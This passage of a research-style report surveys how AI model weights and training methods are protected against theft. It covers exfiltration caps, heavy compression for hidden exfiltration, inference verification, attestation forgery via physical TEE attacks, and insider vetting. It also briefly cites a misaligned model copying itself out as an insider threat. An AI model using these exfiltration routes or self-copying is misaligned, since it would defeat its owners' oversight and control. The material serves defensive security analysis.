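Size doesn't protect a model small enough to run in a vehicle. At 100 kilobytes per second, a thief could copy the 4 GB model in the table in about 11 hours. To make the theft take 45 years, the owner would have to limit the transfer to about 3 bytes per second.

A model's size can stop it being carried off over a network if its outputs are tiny. Suppose a 4 GB sound classifier on shore gives each recording one of 50 labels. A label carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so 10,000 labels a day come to about 7 kilobytes. If nothing else can leave, stealing the classifier would take more than 1,500 years. This protection depends on the model being much larger than its outputs, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls where it isn't.

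Fine-tuning can leave only a small part of a large model secret. An agency might take an open-weight model and add new weights trained on classified reports. A thief can download the original and steal only the additions, which may take up a few hundred megabytes. At 100 kilobytes per second, 400 megabytes would take just over an hour to send. Merging the additions into the main file wouldn't help much, because a thief inside the enclave could subtract the public weights and send out the difference.

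### How far a thief can compress the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tried to find out how large k could be. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work quickly without further training. A thief can compress a model much more heavily, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with extra training.

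They assume that the thief already controls the server and can read the weights, but has to send them out over the network, hidden in answers to fake accounts. Their example is a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights that take up 3.6 TB. The thief has 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of the output and compresses the weights 32-fold. Those assumptions give the following times:

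| What each account receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability 0.999^T. For text alone, compression raises that probability from about 0.2% to 83%.

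The type of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that produces images and speech, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights.

Their experiments support part of the case for heavy compression. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 14-fold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After the repair training, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities had survived in the compressed file.

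A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Fivefold compression lowered its score from 70.5% to 65.5%, and tenfold compression lowered it to 48.5%. This model got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. The suggestion that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama 3 70B is based only on how close the compressed numbers stayed to the originals. The compressed model's abilities were not fully tested.

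An owner should probably plan for tenfold compression and treat 100-fold as speculative. Many companies already store their models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, so a thief could compress them less. For example, going from 4 bits to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

The scenario is less realistic for a classified network, where nobody can open 200,000 fake accounts. But hostile software could collect the weights on an ordinary computer elsewhere on the network until somebody carried them out on a drive, so the thief wouldn't have to send them abroad at the capped rate.

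Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal with extra training that made them less compressible. This increased the compressed size by only 3–10%, which barely offsets the tenfold reduction from compression.

Their second defence keeps changing the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. In one part of a language model, only the product QᵀK of two matrices affects the output. The owner can pick any invertible matrix O, replace Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀQ and replace K with OK. The product stays the same:

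(QᵀO⁻¹)(OK) = QᵀK

The thief can use the unchanging product to realign the pieces. Brown and colleagues did this with few resources for one layer of a small model. Rebuilding the whole model looked much harder, so the defence might still delay the thief.

### Checking that answers really come from the model

Reducing f, the share of traffic that can carry stolen data, also slows a theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* by checking whether the model really wrote its answers.

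When a model writes, the computer uses random numbers to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. If those random numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, a second run with the same model, prompt and seed should pick almost the same tokens. A thief who changes words to hide data in them will cause mismatches. The check works as follows:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
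2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model checks a random sample of the answers.
3. Security staff investigate answers with tokens that the trusted copy would have been very unlikely to pick.

The second server checks each answer by reading it all in one pass and working out which token it would have picked at each position. Writing the answer again would take several times as much compute.

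Runs that nobody has tampered with can still differ, because rounding varies slightly with the order of the calculations. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice. A thief can hide data in those choices without failing the check. If the checker would accept m tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ m bits.

The sum of those bits is the most a thief can leak without being flagged. The team tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, this limit was below 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. Combined with the cap of 100 kilobytes per second, this means stealing 1 TB would take 63 years without compression, or about six with tenfold compression.

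To steal the model faster, a thief has to send answers that fail the check. If 1% of answers fail, checking 460 at random gives the owner a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 100 times lower. The 5,000 analysts in the earlier example would receive about 33 million tokens a day. If the agency checked every token, the first rate could produce up to 330,000 false flags a day and the second about 3,300. Either way, staff would have to look for patterns across users or machines, and the paper leaves the method to each owner.

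The method covers only data hidden in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues exclude copying through a developer's laptop, physical theft of the machine, and side channels such as the timing of answers, traces in the processor's cache and changes in power use. A timing channel may be far too slow for a whole model, but 256 well-timed delays could send the decryption key to a thief who already has an encrypted copy. The check can't detect distillation either, because the copier trains on genuine answers.

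The owner also has to trust the logs, the random selection, the seeds and the checking server. An attacker who can choose the seeds can hide data in answers that look genuine. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the owner has another machine to guard. On a classified network, the logs would also be a serious target because they hold every prompt and answer.

### Fingerprints in stolen copies

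If a theft succeeds anyway, a fingerprint can help the owner find out which copy the thief took. A fingerprint, also called a forensic watermark, is a message hidden in the weights that might record the server and the date. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each one slightly. An error-correcting code keeps the message readable even if some of it is damaged. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

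They consider this the most promising of their defences because it needs few resources and survived fine-tuning. After training on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message. But this was a mild test, since the repair training in their compression experiment used about 800 times as many tokens, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A thief with two copies that carry different marks could also compare them to find the altered weights.

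If each copy had a different fingerprint, an agency could tell whether a leaked model came from its own servers, another agency's or the company's. It would then know where to start investigating and which secrets to treat as lost.

But the owner needs the stolen weights to read the fingerprint, and may never get them if a foreign intelligence service runs them on its own isolated network. Identifying a copy also doesn't bring it back, as Mistral's leak showed.

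## Can secure hardware keep a model hidden while it runs?

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief down, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the server from reading the weights. Even if the weights are encrypted on disk, an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, and they stay readable in memory for as long as the model runs.

Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the operating system never receives. It also turns off the debugging tools that would show what the program is doing.

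### From encrypted weights to encrypted answers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how such a system can work. Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular. Slightly simplified, and with an agency running a company's model, the steps are:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a key, K, and delivers the encrypted file. The agency can keep it on ordinary disks.
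2. The agency's server starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE. The hardware calculates a hash of the loader, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the hash into a document and signs it with a secret key of its own. This is attestation.
4. A key server checks that the signature traces back to genuine hardware and that the hash belongs to an approved loader. It then encrypts K with the loader's public key and sends it back. Only the loader has the private key, so only the loader can recover K.
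5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chip, which has to pass an attestation check of its own.
6. An analyst's computer checks the attestation too and encrypts the prompt so that only the loader can read it. The loader encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

An administrator who copies the disk or the server's main memory gets only encrypted data. If the administrator changes the loader to print the weights, the loader's hash changes and the key server does not send K.

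### Protecting the company and the agency from each other

The same steps can hide the government's prompts from the company and the company's weights from the government's administrators. Both sides still have to trust the loader, because it handles both secrets in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that both sides inspect its source code. The two sides also need to know that the running program matches that code, since whoever compiles it could add something. One solution is a build process that always produces the same file from the same code, so that each side can compile the loader and compare the results.

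A TEE helps the agency more when the vendor's staff can access the classified network. If the vendor has no access, as Anthropic says is the case for its own models, it already can't read the prompts. OpenAI's cleared engineers, however, work on its classified deployment. With a TEE, they could maintain the servers without being able to read the prompts, although any safety software that checks prompts would also have to run inside the TEE.

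The company would like to run the key server on its own premises, because whoever controls the server can release K to any program. But a loader on an air-gapped network can't reach a server there, and a key server on the agency's machines would put K within reach of the agency's administrators. For its two highest security levels, RAND recommends generating and storing the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

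Old loaders are another risk. If someone finds a flaw in a loader after the agency has replaced it, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation with its genuine hash and exploit the flaw to read the weights. The key server has to reject every withdrawn version, and there could be many over a 25-year secrecy period.

### What current AI chips lack

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels, provided the trusted execution environment (TEE) resists physical attack. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers of current commercial products exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which state the attacks a product should withstand.

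The draft SL5 standard also criticises the AI chips' dependence on the server's main processor. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking both rely on a TEE in that processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, likewise bases attestation on the main processor. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose weights in an Nvidia chip.

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to have its own built-in protection. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally, then encrypt the results before the rest of the server could access them. The main processor would only pass along data it couldn't read. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way.

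Even a chip that runs only approved code could leak a model's weights. In a composition attack, a hostile server combines individually harmless operations into a sequence that copies out the weights. Ascend-CC counters this by checking that operations run in an approved order. Another option is to merge the operations into larger programs that have already been checked for leaks. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

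A buyer can't add the missing features to a finished chip, so an agency that wants them has to persuade the manufacturer to design them in. That may be difficult, because commercial cloud companies buy far more AI chips than any agency does.

### Physical attacks on the processor

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same weakness. Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

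c = E(K, a, m)

Here m is the data, a is its address in memory, K is the processor's memory key and c is the encrypted result. Writing the same data to the same address again produces the same c. Someone watching the memory can therefore see when a value repeats and gradually work out which encrypted value stands for which original.

The remedy is to include a value in the encryption that changes with every write. An older Intel design for consumer computers did this and resisted such attacks, but a software update can't add the feature to existing server processors. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attacks for speed.

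The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier research estimate of about $170,000 for a similar setup. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can forge the signed document in step 3, and the key server will then send K to an ordinary computer, where the weights are easy to copy. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads outside any TEE, so they didn't have to break into the AI chip itself.

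A spy can forge the document without access to the server that runs the model. If the key server trusts every genuine processor of a certain type, the spy can buy one, extract its key at home and sign the forged document with it. The owner can prevent this by having the key server accept only the processors in the owner's building.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel names three recent generations of its server processors and repeats that attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Their position is defensible for a cloud provider that guards its buildings, but it leaves physical defence entirely to whoever runs the building.

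Guards don't help against an attack that needs only software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists a 2026 paper on extracting the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors without any physical device. Because that secret is built into the chip, an update probably can't restore trust in a processor once an attacker has extracted it.

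The AI chip's own memory may be exposed too. *C8s* says Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the chip only controls access to this memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it examines the point directly and cites a detailed study of these chips, while *C8s* mentions it in passing. Reading the memory with a probe would still be much harder than fitting a device into a memory slot, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the processor.

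### When the adversary controls the building

A TEE seriously hinders a spy who breaks in over the network or a dishonest administrator who never enters the server room. Someone who can open a server unobserved is a much greater threat. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centers resist physical attacks better because someone has to install the attack device, and a SCIF-style building should make that even harder.

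The company can't rely on the same guards to protect its weights from the government, because the government employs them. A TEE would stop an administrator acting alone, but an agency that decided to take the weights could open its own servers and spend as long as it needed. The company still depends mainly on its contract and the law to protect the weights from its customer. The government's prompts are better protected from the company, which doesn't control the building and would have to send someone in to attack the hardware.

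An invading army could also take the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server off except when a machine needs to load the weights, to prevent unexpected requests for the key. This would also help during an invasion, because the invaders couldn't use a forged attestation to get the key from a server that is off. The staff would still have to shut down the running machines and destroy the key server before the invaders reached them.

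### How much slower is confidential inference?

Confidential computing costs little speed on a well-tuned server and a lot on a badly tuned one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts, one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
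| Answering prompts, four chips, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering prompts, eight chips, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering prompts, one chip, one common program as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training, eight chips | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands that the main processor sends them. Each command took about 16 microseconds with the protection on, compared with 3.5 without it. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. After Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

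The low figures for several chips apply when the model writes long answers. Reading a long prompt makes the chips exchange a lot of encrypted data, and long prompts with short answers were among the cases with penalties of 30–40%. An agency that uses its model to summarize long reports in a few lines could face similar penalties. It can reduce them by spreading the model over no more chips than it needs.

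Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, and they assumed that the protection works. They also left out start-up time and traffic between servers. Jain and colleagues cite two academic papers for a delay of about 10–20%, though at least one of those papers tested Nvidia's older H100 chip. An agency should probably plan for this higher range until it has measured its own system. If it lost 15% of its output, it would need about 118 servers to do the work of 100.

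Nvidia's protection is also limited for very large models because it covers only the links between chips in one server or, in its newest systems, one rack. Jain and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to the ordinary network between racks, and that a single machine without the feature is enough to break the protection. It also disables the usual tools for diagnosing slow programs, which is a nuisance in a facility where few outside engineers can come in to help.

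### Disguising the weights in memory

CloakLM, the software that Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, assumes that a thief may manage to copy an AI chip's memory and makes the copy hard to use. Normally, a model's weights lie in long unbroken stretches, in roughly the order in which the model uses them. Someone with a raw copy can work out from this where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM disrupts the pattern in three ways:

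- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across memory in pieces of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.
- It fills spare capacity on the link between the main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

CloakLM cut the share of memory in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Without CloakLM, the team rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes consist of 32 pieces, which can go in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) orders, too many to try.

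The team measured no slowdown in normal operation. Loading took about one extra second per gigabyte. Each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, which hardly mattered if it happened once every 1,500 steps.

However, the pieces contain the real weights, so a thief could look for statistical signs of which ones belong together instead of trying every order. If the agency had fine-tuned an open-weight model, the thief could probably match most pieces to the public original. The tests covered two earlier attack methods, one of them only in simulation, and didn't include an attacker who had adapted to CloakLM.

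Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They consider the defence successful if rebuilding the model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. That target is sensible for a commercial model but not for one trained on secret recordings, because a thief without the recordings can't train an equivalent. A foreign state could also keep the scattered pieces for decades and try again to rebuild the model with better methods.

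CloakLM doesn't protect the model from whoever runs the server, since they can use the operating system's records to find every piece of it. It could be a low-overhead addition to a TEE, which restricts access to the memory but apparently leaves its contents readable.

### Computing on encrypted data

The most complete solution would be never to decrypt anything on the server. Homomorphic encryption allows this because certain operations on encrypted numbers, written ⊕ and ⊗ here, match ordinary addition and multiplication:

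E(a) ⊕ E(b) = E(a + b)

E(a) ⊗ E(b) = E(a × b)

A language model's computation consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and software can use these to approximate the other operations. If a server did this arithmetic on encrypted values, a spy who tapped its memory would find only encrypted values, so the model's secrecy wouldn't depend on who controlled the building.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones, and each multiplication adds random noise that the computer has to clear away before it corrupts the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method was not mature enough for AI inference. Jungho Moon and colleagues reported in *THOR* (2024) that processing 128 tokens with BERT-base, an old model with about 110 million weights, took ten minutes on one AI chip. Without encryption it takes a few milliseconds,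 which is roughly 100,000 times faster.

A related method splits every number into random shares and gives them to several computers, none of which can read the data alone. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong and colleagues ran a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on three computers, taking about five minutes per token. At that rate, a page of 650 tokens would take more than two days. Newer methods are probably faster than either of these, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to be practical for an office assistant.

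Many demonstrations of homomorphic encryption encrypt only the user's data and leave the weights readable on the server. Encrypting the weights as well makes the computation even slower. If the same key decrypts both the answers and the weights, whoever reads the answers can also decrypt the model. The company and the agency would have to split the key so that neither could use it alone.

A small classifier on shore might be the exception. If the submarine-sound classifier were about as demanding as BERT-base and ran at the speed reported in *THOR*, processing 10,000 recordings a day would need about 70 AI chips running continuously. A navy might accept that expense and a ten-minute wait per recording to protect a secret for 45 years. Encrypting the weights would require more chips, but nobody seems to have shown publicly how many more for a model of this kind.

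## How are insiders prevented from taking a model or its methods?

An insider is anyone with authorised access, and Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* counts special knowledge of how an organisation works as part of that access. Even a navy that ran its sonar classifier on encrypted data would need insiders to hold the keys, repair the servers and check the results. Insiders matter most on isolated networks because outsiders have few other ways to get in.

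### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

An organisation can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, but it can't restrict its training methods this way because engineers have to read, discuss and change them. The same method may be in code, a slide presentation, an old chat message and several people's memories. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND therefore added attack routes that hardly matter for weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees, and steering a friendly conversation towards secret work.

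Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. Stolen methods are useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory using methods two years out of date needs eight times as much computing to match current performance. The estimate also implies that most general methods lose their value quickly, though a technique for identifying one class of submarine could stay useful for as long as the boats are in service.

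The chance of a leak over a long secrecy period depends heavily on how many people know the method. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away in any year. If 200 people know it, the chance of a leak within 25 years is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. With ten people, it is about 22%. But if those ten jobs change hands every five years, 50 people will have learned the method by the end, and because those who leave still remember it, the chance rises to about 53%.

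### Clearances, compartments and two-person rules

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in the SF-86, a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. Investigators check the answers, and for higher clearances they also interview people who know the applicant. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for security vetting across the government, according to ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024).

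Until recently, staff with a top secret clearance normally had a new investigation every five years, and those with a secret clearance every ten. If a problem arose at a random time, the next check would be two and a half or five years away on average, respectively. Continuous vetting shortens this delay by automatically searching criminal, financial and other records. The Pentagon had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in it by late 2021.

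Under the UK Government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), the state vets contractors' staff and the employer manages them afterwards. The government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) describes this "aftercare" as a mixture of monitoring, discipline and support for people in difficulty. Support is a sensible security measure because a foreign agent may offer to help an employee with debts if the employer doesn't.

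Compartments narrow access further, to cleared people who need the material for their work. Technicians who replace broken chips don't need to know how the AI model was trained, and analysts who ask it questions don't need access to the model file.

Two-person rules stop anyone from acting alone. A computer can enforce such a rule on a model's decryption key, K, by splitting it in two. It picks a random string K₁ of the same length and calculates

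K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. Two custodians each keep one part. Combining the parts in the same way gives K back, but either part alone reveals nothing about it.

Two custodians can still conspire. NIST's control catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in part, suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. Random rotation prevents conspirators from choosing the day they serve together, but it doesn't keep them apart for long. With 20 custodians there are 190 possible pairs, and if a computer picks one at random each day, the chance that two conspirators serve together at least once in 250 working days is about 73%.

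Agencies also log what people do. Executive Order 13587, issued in 2011 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, requires every agency that handles classified information to run an insider-threat programme. A central team compares computer logs with personnel records and other information, because some insiders quarrel with colleagues or grow resentful before they commit a crime. The logs can show that an engineer opened a design document, but the team can't tell from them how much she remembers.

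### How often do vetting and monitoring catch insiders?

No agency seems to have published the share of its disloyal insiders that it catches, and it couldn't work out the true share anyway, because it doesn't know how many it has missed. Official reviews and court records do show how long some of the best-known insiders lasted:

| Insider | Time before arrest | Record under vetting | What exposed the insider |
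|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | About 9 years, to 1994 | Passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 | A search for the cause of lost agents, which matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | About 21 years with breaks, to 2001 | Never took a lie-detector test at the FBI while spying | Russian files bought from a source |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | About 16 years, to 2001 | Passed a lie-detector test in 1994 | Intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent |
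| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | More than a year, to 2023 | Held a top secret clearance | Secret documents that spread online |

Routine vetting didn't expose any of the four. The table is biased towards failure, though, because it omits people whom vetting turned away and employees who decided against stealing because they expected to get caught.

Screening employees for spies is difficult because spies are rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a fairly accurate lie-detector test. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it also fails 1,598 innocent people, and if they set it to fail only 39 innocent people, eight spies pass. Software that flags unusual behaviour has the same difficulty, but investigators can follow up its warnings by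 reading the logs, whereas a failed lie-detector test gives them little to check.

The Teixeira case suggests that people often notice what automatic checks miss. Teixeira leaked documents after the Pentagon had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that members of his unit knew of up to four suspicious incidents, and that some deliberately kept details from security officials. Reporting the incidents fully would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The unit also had no controls on printing, and its night staff could be alone for hours.

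Agencies can also be slow to apply the lessons of a leak. After Edward Snowden took a vast number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency promised a two-person rule for system administrators. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced two-person access to its data centers but didn't consistently lock the server racks. It also hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges.

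An agency also cannot assume that its insider-threat staff are loyal. In 2025, after the FBI received a tip, US prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, who worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. They alleged that he copied classified information by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his clothes. A large model is too big to copy by hand, but a training method might fit on one page.

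### The private version in the draft SL5 standard

A company can't simply request government clearances for everyone who guards its unclassified weights, because clearances exist to control access to classified information. According to *Classification levels*, from Australia's vetting agency (AGSVA), nobody needs a clearance for information without a security classification. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a private scheme with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on a person's access to protected models and critical systems.

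| Level | Screening | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A private version of the SF-86, checked against lawful private sources | A confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Dual authorisation and notice of travel |
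| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians of weights and restrictions after employment |

Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on protected weights that needs dual authorisation. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in a room day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays.

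Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough. A company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's name. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff, and the draft doesn't settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. Companies might need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. Nevo wants government agencies to design the screening and suggests it may need exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent.

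Government help would probably improve private vetting, but all the spies in the table had government clearances. Private vetting matters mainly for the companies that supply models, because agencies' staff are already cleared. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are only just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the level meant to stop insiders. If that is right, a spy who wants an unmodified commercial model would do better to get a job at the company that makes it than at an agency.

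### RAND's five levels for protecting methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level builds on the one below, and all but the first rely on compartments. RAND illustrates them with an invented company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the new method depends on the choice of training data.

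| Level | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | She logs in and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who gives her a summary |
| ISL3 | A colleague cleared for the recipe's compartment writes a summary without the secret details, and software logs the transfer and looks for unusual requests |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her, and each compartment has its own encryption keys |
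| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office without access to the technical details passes on her request, and two people carry the answer to her on a drive |

From ISL2 up, a thief who takes over the researcher's account gets only what the researcher received. A state would therefore need a spy in each compartment it wants to reach. The unique marks at ISL4 help trace a leak. For example, if a document has ten places where either of two wordings would do, the company can make 2^10, or 1,024, different copies.

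An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can undo this separation by suggesting a secret technique to a programmer in the wrong compartment. At ISL4, RAND would ban assistants that send data to outside vendors, but a company would also need to restrict what its own assistant can read. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

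The top two levels would restrict people's personal lives as well as their work. At ISL4, staff need approval to travel abroad, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and must submit to searches when they leave secure rooms. They also have to take holidays so that a substitute can notice anything odd. At ISL5, staff can no longer work remotely on secret methods, access is limited to people cleared under one country's system, and some staff may have to live on site. No one in the most sensitive compartments may work in another at the same time, which is awkward because progress in AI often comes from combining ideas.

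### Are the restrictions worth the cost?

RAND's experts largely agreed that protecting against states would require strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether particular organisations should pay for them. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded, compartmented buildings were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. RAND counts only one of the 20 participants as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threat than to judge how much the measures would harm research.

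Recruitment may suffer most. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A citizens-only rule would exclude many of these people, although a degree doesn't determine nationality and naturalised Americans can hold clearances. A top secret clearance can also take more than six months, longer than the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated closed models had over open ones.

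Supporters of strict nationality rules point out that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who live in its country. The four insiders in the table were all American citizens, but this is weak evidence against these rules. The United States gives clearances almost exclusively to citizens, so nearly all insiders with clearances who spy are bound to be citizens.

The wartime atomic bomb project shows both the benefit and the risk of letting scientists share their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer won more freedom for scientists at Los Alamos to discuss what they were doing with one another. This probably helped them finish the bomb sooner. It also gave Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, a wider view of the project. Compartments would have limited what he learned about the rest of the work, but he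 would still have known his own part, which was central to the design.

Companies are reluctant to invest heavily in security alone because, Nevo argues, they would lose ground to rivals that don't, which is a good reason for governments to set common rules. He also recommends quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's credentials. These would give much better evidence about the controls than anything now public, though they wouldn't test whether a real employee would leak secrets.

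Strict rules are easiest to justify at a government site that only runs a finished model, because very few people there need access to the weights and nobody needs the training methods. They also make sense for a small team that trains a submarine-sound classifier, since its secrets may last 45 years. A commercial laboratory has a weaker case for ISL5, because most of its methods will be outdated within a few years and the restrictions could drive away the people who would invent the next ones. ISL3 looks more suitable for such a company, because RAND designed it to stop insiders and thinks an ordinary business could still operate under it.

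## How are stored copies protected over decades?

Vetting and two-person rules protect the copies of a model that its owner controls, but not a copy that a foreign state already has. If one government site sends another a 200-gigabyte file of weights over an encrypted link, a spy can record the traffic and keep it until somebody builds a machine that can decrypt it. A spy can do the same with a stolen encrypted backup drive. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

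Recorded training data could be a worse loss than recorded weights. An agency might send a whole archive to the site that trains its model, and a thief who decrypts the archive gets the full text of every report without having to extract it from a model.

Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) modelled an attacker's expenses in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* and found that storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later costs a trivial amount, so the real expense is decryption. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, warns of this risk. The NSA claims that attackers are already harvesting data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. No public case seems to involve an AI model, but as with other thefts of weights,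 the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Which encryption would a quantum computer break?

An encrypted link normally combines two methods. Symmetric encryption, such as AES, protects the data itself, using the same key to encrypt and decrypt it. Public-key methods let two machines agree on that key over an open line.

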